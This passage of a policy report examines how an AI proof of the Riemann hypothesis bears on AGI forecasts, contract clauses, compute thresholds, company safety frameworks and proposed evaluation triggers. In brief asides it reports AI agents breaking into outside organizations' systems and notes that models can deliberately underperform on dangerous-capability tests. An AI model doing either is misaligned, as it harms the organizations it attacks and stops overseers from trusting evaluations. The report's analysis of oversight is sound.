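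The price also wasn't a very careful estimate. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low before the proof, but calls the jump an overreaction. The same market gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution in the remaining 37 days of 2026, which he also considered too high. He thought the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low to make sense, since the probability should rise as people have more time to solve the problem. Inconsistent prices across deadlines probably reflect a few traders reacting to news.

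AGI forecasts are even harder to connect to the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days of November, including Chandrasekaran's paper on quantum gravity and Craig's work on the Standard Model. Someone who moved their AGI forecast earlier at the end of the month could have been responding to any of these, or to METR's October estimate that AI research had sped up.

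Many of the people who reacted most strongly already expected AGI soon. Häggström wrote two days after the announcement that AI might be able to start improving itself within months, but he had already argued this in an earlier post. At the end of 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, already gave a 50% chance of a minimal form of AGI by 2028. If he gave an earlier date in late 2026, the change would reflect a year of progress in programming and AI research as well as mathematics, and it could only be small because 2028 was already so close.

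The cleanest way to measure how a proof changes people's beliefs is to ask them for conditional forecasts, meaning what they would believe if it happened, as Christiano did with the Olympiad. Alexander lists conditional forecasting first among the abilities that AI forecasters have yet to demonstrate. It would be particularly useful here because a machine could answer hundreds of these questions before each new result, without knowing which of the imagined results would occur.

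### Financial markets

Traders have money at stake, so their reaction might seem more trustworthy than a commentator's. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that the best place to look is the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. A standard formula from economics relates it to expected growth:

r = δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, δ measures how much people prefer having money now to having it later, g is the expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If δ is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If they expect growth of 10% instead, the rate rises to 11%, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. People who expect AI to kill them also have less reason to save, so either expectation should raise long-term rates.

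Mowshowitz headed his section on the reaction to the Riemann proof "The Market Does Not Care". A weak market reaction would be evidence that investors did not see the proof as a sign of imminent transformation. They might still be wrong, since bond traders have no special knowledge of number theory or AI research. They might also have already expected rapid progress, which would have left them little reason to trade on the proof.

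Share prices are a worse guide. A company's shares can rise because investors expect it to sell more software, even if they don't expect AI to transform the economy. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only a day when Alpöge announced the proof, so there was almost no earlier price to compare with, and newly listed shares often move sharply anyway.

### Were forecasters wrong about mathematics or about AI?

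Forecasters underestimated how good AI would become at mathematics, well beyond the case of the Riemann hypothesis. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier in September 2026. The panel's forecast may not have included that tier. Forecasters also underestimated AI's performance on the MATH test and the Olympiad.

Forecasters who misjudged when AI would solve a great mathematical problem may not have been equally wrong about transformative AI. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey had expected AI to solve such a problem at about the same time as it overtook people at every kind of work. AI solved one about 24 years earlier than they expected. They could keep the two dates together and conclude that AI will soon overtake people at everything, or they could decide that they were wrong to expect both at the same time.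 The 2026 models' poor results on practical work at least partly support the second conclusion.

How far a surprise in one area should change a forecast in another depends on whether forecasters tend to make the same error in both. If the errors follow a bell curve, the rule is:

revision = correlation × surprise

with the revision and the surprise both measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Suppose a forecaster expected transformative AI in 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, and the Riemann proof came two standard deviations earlier than she had expected. If the correlation between her errors is 0.2, she should bring her date forward by four years, to 2046. If it is 0.8, she should bring it forward by 16 years, to 2034.

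The correlation probably isn't close to 1, since forecasts for driverless cars were too early while forecasts for mathematics were too late. Regulation, manufacturing and customer adoption also delay many economic effects, however capable the software is. Mayland was more optimistic than most of the panel about Millennium problems but much more cautious than the median expert about driverless taxis, forecasting that they would make 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the expert median of 7.3%.

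AI research is the strongest reason to expect a higher correlation. Häggström discusses a suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis fell early because it was easier than people thought. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted this but replied that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier than people think. Forecasters judged both problems mainly by how hard they are for humans. If that is a poor guide to what is hard for machines, forecasters should be less confident that AI research will stay out of machines' reach.

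Soares's reply gives forecasters a reason to widen their range of dates, including towards much earlier ones. It is weaker evidence for any particular early date, because people can also underestimate how hard a problem is, as Simon and Newell did. To decide how far to revise their dates, forecasters need evidence about AI research itself, such as METR's estimate of the speed-up and the uneven results of OpenAI's agents.

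## Contracts, laws and safety rules that need a threshold

A forecaster can raise her estimate by a few points and wait for more evidence, but a contract or law must make clear at any given moment whether a company has to make a payment or run a safety test. A landmark problem in mathematics looks like a promising trigger for these obligations because a computer can check a proof.

### The AGI clause

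One major contract used AGI itself as the trigger. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from that announcement to its removal.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough to meet this definition. The definition is also hard to apply. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney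 points out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Two companies in a dispute could therefore count different jobs and disagree about whether the same model qualifies.

A 2023 agreement between the companies used a number instead. As Willison recounts, The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Somebody would have had to forecast sales to apply this test, because it required the *ability* to generate the profits, not the profits themselves. The figure makes more sense as a way to decide when investors had earned enough than as a test for AGI, since a narrow but very popular product could have met the condition and a generally intelligent system that was too expensive to run could have failed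 it.

Fortune (2025) reports that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, even though it stood to gain from declaring it. OpenAI and Microsoft then agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. According to Microsoft (2025), verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted through 2030. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032 either way, so the declaration now mattered much less. Microsoft didn't say in its announcement who would choose the experts or what test they would use.

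The panel never had to decide, because the companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says the payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. The companies had replaced AGI with calendar dates, which nobody can dispute but which don't depend on what AI can do.

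Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, therefore risked nothing under the contract when he introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Even under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would only have sent the question to the panel.

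The experts would have struggled to answer it. AGI Society notes that Brockman gave no definition or test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. A capability profile would have shown the experts Astra's gaps, but not which gaps the contract allowed. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

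### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the question of AGI by regulating models according to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train them. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This gives about 2 × 10²² operations for Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵.

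The larger model would exceed the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk" and so carry extra duties. As quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model can also qualify through technical evaluations, including benchmarks, or through a decision by the Commission, made on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A famous proof might prompt such an alert, but the article doesn't mention proofs.

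California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has a higher threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that it covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. The law uses compute to decide which developers to cover, and possible harm to define the catastrophes they should try to prevent, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people.

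The great advantage of a compute threshold is that it gives more warning than any solved problem can. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, so a duty can start before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that the same amount of compute produces more ability every year. Suppose better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with a third of the compute each year. After three years they would need only 1/27 as much, so a model trained with 4 × 10²³ operations could match one that had needed 10²⁵, and a fixed threshold would miss it. As budgets grow, more models also cross the threshold, including ones that are no longer exceptional. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the European threshold within months.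 Experts and governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

California has made its threshold hard to change. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 records that lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department sends the legislature recommended changes each year.

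Training compute also doesn't include the computing a company uses to run a model. OpenAI used thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes but only one for most of its October results. A threshold based on training compute doesn't distinguish between these two uses of the same model.

### Dangerous capabilities

The leading AI companies have safety frameworks that describe what they will do if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability. They revise these frameworks often. The 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all listed helping to make weapons and automating AI research among those capabilities. The thresholds for automating AI research are the most relevant here, because Yudkowsky's warning about the Riemann proof depends on that capability.

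| Framework (2025 version) | Lower threshold for AI research | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company | AI progress runs at twice its average rate for 2018–2024 |
| OpenAI | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | A model can improve itself without people, shown for example by a new generation taking a fifth as long as in 2024 |
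| Google DeepMind | People have used a model to speed up AI progress substantially | A model can replace any Google team working on AI, at similar cost |

None of them names a scientific feat. OpenAI's higher threshold comes closest because it describes an achievement rather than a test score, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had been met the way they can check a proof.

These thresholds are more directly related to the danger than a proof in number theory is, but it is much harder to tell whether they have been met. Anthropic's higher threshold, for example, is two years of progress in one. The company estimated that effective training compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing, had grown about 35-fold a year, so meeting the threshold would mean growth of 35², or roughly a thousandfold, in a year. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled appears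 to meet the threshold, but METR used a later baseline and a different measure of progress, and its range was wide, so two careful readers could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

### Precursor traits

On the day Brockman announced the AGI era, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. They introduced it on 23 September, and it has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to most definitions of AGI. The final text seems to set a higher bar. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system must beat people in most domains, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment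 of humanity. A court would face much the same question as the panel in the Microsoft contract, but with prison sentences of up to 20 years at stake.

The bill has two other triggers. It would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. It would also ban systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Another is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

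Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw systems already in use, since the sponsors themselves said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason is a libertarian magazine and opposes the bill, but it has found a real ambiguity. OpenAI's research intern automates well-defined tasks, while people still choose the priorities. The ban covers it if automating part of the research process is enough, but probably not if a system must automate the whole process. The sponsors may be willing to ban existing systems, but then the trait wouldn't give advance warning.

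None of the rules so far uses a scientific feat as a trigger.

| Rule | Trigger | Can people settle it quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI contract, until April 2026 | AGI, verified by a panel from October 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or equivalent capabilities | Yes for compute, if the developer keeps records |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, with the same records |
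| Company frameworks | A specified dangerous capability | Sometimes, after long testing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Superintelligence, any of six traits, or 10²⁵ operations | Yes for compute, doubtful for the rest |

### If solving a Millennium problem had been the trigger

Suppose a law passed in 2025 had required AI companies to stop training more capable models once AI solved a Millennium problem. If a Lean-checked proof had been enough, the duty would have begun on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. If the law had required the Clay Mathematics Institute to recognize the solution, the duty could not have begun before late 2028.

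Even the earlier date would have been too late for some harms, because AI agents had already broken into outside organizations' computer systems in June and July. Breaking into a computer doesn't require the ability to solve a Millennium problem, so there was no reason to expect the proof to come first. If nobody had tried Navier–Stokes that summer, the law would still not have been in effect by early November.

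If the same law had stopped Anthropic's training in September because of OpenAI's proof, it might have been a false alarm about catastrophe as well as a late response to the break-ins. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

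METR's judgment doesn't prove that it would have been a false alarm. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. METR was also judging Anthropic's models as of July, not the model behind OpenAI's proof. If models are safe mainly because they can't do very much, a striking new ability is a good reason to reassess their risk.

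An earlier trigger wouldn't necessarily have prevented the break-ins either, because that also depends on what the rule requires. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and almost certainly already covered OpenAI. It requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't stop them from running risky tests.

How costly the response is also affects whether a feat is a sensible trigger. Let F be the cost of acting when transformative AI isn't near, and M the cost of failing to act when it is. If acting in time would avoid all of M, it is worthwhile when:

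odds that transformative AI is near > F / M

If the method works across many fields, a solution raises the forecaster's odds from 0.25 to 0.75. It should therefore change what she does only if a false alarm is between a quarter and three quarters as harmful as a missed warning. If a false alarm is less harmful than that, she should act without waiting for a solution, and if it is more harmful, she should not act even after one. If the method works only for mathematics and programming, her odds rise to just 0.28, so a solution would change her decision about hardly any response.

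### Who controls the trigger

A company can choose whether to attempt a problem. OpenAI put its agents on Navier–Stokes because of a rumor about competitors, when a solution promised publicity and placed no legal restrictions on the company. If a solution had required OpenAI to halt training, it could have given the agents something else to do. A burdensome duty would lead companies to put too little effort into a famous problem, whereas people applying Goodhart's law usually expect too much.

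This would also make the problem a poor indicator. If companies were avoiding it, a forecaster could infer very little about their models' abilities from the fact that it was still unsolved.

A company could avoid a threshold tied to proving the Riemann hypothesis by not working on the problem, and it would lose little except publicity. It could also avoid a compute threshold by training smaller models, but those models would be less capable than it wanted.

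The company can also choose which model to use on a problem. Anyone can try a public model on a famous problem, so the company can't prevent a solution, but outsiders can't use an internal one. Unreleased models found both the Navier–Stokes and the Riemann proofs, so a rule that applied only to released products would have missed the systems that mattered most in 2026. SB 53 avoids this by covering developers from the start of training, and the Sanders–Casar bill covers internal use.

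A company facing an expensive duty could also delay announcing a result. Alpöge had his four days before he announced it, and a company could wait months. It could publish a partial result first, or stress a mathematician's contribution and argue that AI hadn't solved the problem by itself. A company could make this argument about the Riemann proof, since Alpöge steered Claude.

Sometimes it isn't clear which company should have the duty. Alpöge and Buckmaster used models from several companies for their work on the Euler equations. Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with an Anthropic model. Whoever drafts a rule would have to decide whether the user or the developer is responsible, and what happens when several developers contributed.

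### The case for feats

Feats are easier to verify than the other triggers. A model can deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, and a company can describe its results selectively, but neither can fake a theorem whose formal statement experts have vetted and whose proof several independent checkers accept. Such a proof therefore sets a firm minimum on what a system can do with whatever human help it had. Outsiders can check the Riemann proof themselves, which they can't do with METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up.

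The record of 2026 gives little support to another plausible argument supporters could make, that a famous result gets politicians' attention in a way that a count of operations never will. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement of the superintelligence bill referred to one of the summer's break-ins. The announcement came five days before the Navier–Stokes proof. In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, according to Reason. Incidents and measurements had got Congress's attention before anyone announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

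### Using a feat to start a check

A feat would work better as a trigger if it led to an investigation instead of an immediate halt. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky described a suitable form of rule, which he calls an if-then commitment. A company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will delay releasing the model or developing it further until certain protections are in place. For example, if a model could guide a beginner through making a chemical or biological weapon, the company would have to prevent people from using it that way and keep the model from being stolen. Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about whether such a model is coming can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

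His "if" is a dangerous capability, and solving a mathematical problem isn't one. But solving one could trigger tests for dangerous capabilities. If a company's model solved a problem on a published list, outside evaluators would get access to that model within 30 days, whether or not it had been released. They would test whether it could automate AI research, attack computer systems or help make weapons. The company would have to do more, such as strengthen security or pause, only if the results were bad.

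Suppose 90% of dangerous models would solve a listed problem, and so would 30% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the evaluators would correctly flag 80% of the dangerous models they tested and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones, whether or not a model had solved the problem for the same reasons. The results would be:

| Rule | Dangerous models restricted | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|
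| Restrict after a solution | 90% | 30% |
| Test after a solution, restrict if flagged | 72% | 3% |
| Test every model, restrict if flagged | 80% | 10% |

The extra check cuts false alarms by a factor of ten but misses more of the models that are dangerous. Some of those would never solve a listed problem, so training compute and serious incidents should also trigger a check. Testing every model would catch more, but thorough testing takes experts' time and access to unreleased systems, both of which are scarce. A surprising proof could help evaluators decide which model to examine next.

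The check would also give companies less reason to hide a result, because an evaluation costs far less than a halt to training. The rule could further reduce that incentive by starting the 30 days when the company first had a complete proof and by requiring the company to keep the model's records. The people drafting it would need to settle beforehand the formal statement of each problem, how much human help is allowed, and which company must provide access.

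They would also have to decide how famous a problem must be to count. If the list had included only the Millennium problems, the first check would have started in September 2026. If it had also included Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a check would have started on 20 May, before the June and July break-ins. Nobody can say whether evaluators would have found anything in time, and someone would have had to list the conjecture before knowing that AI could solve it. A longer list is more likely to include such a problem. It also makes each solution weaker evidence, but that matters less when a solution only triggers a test.
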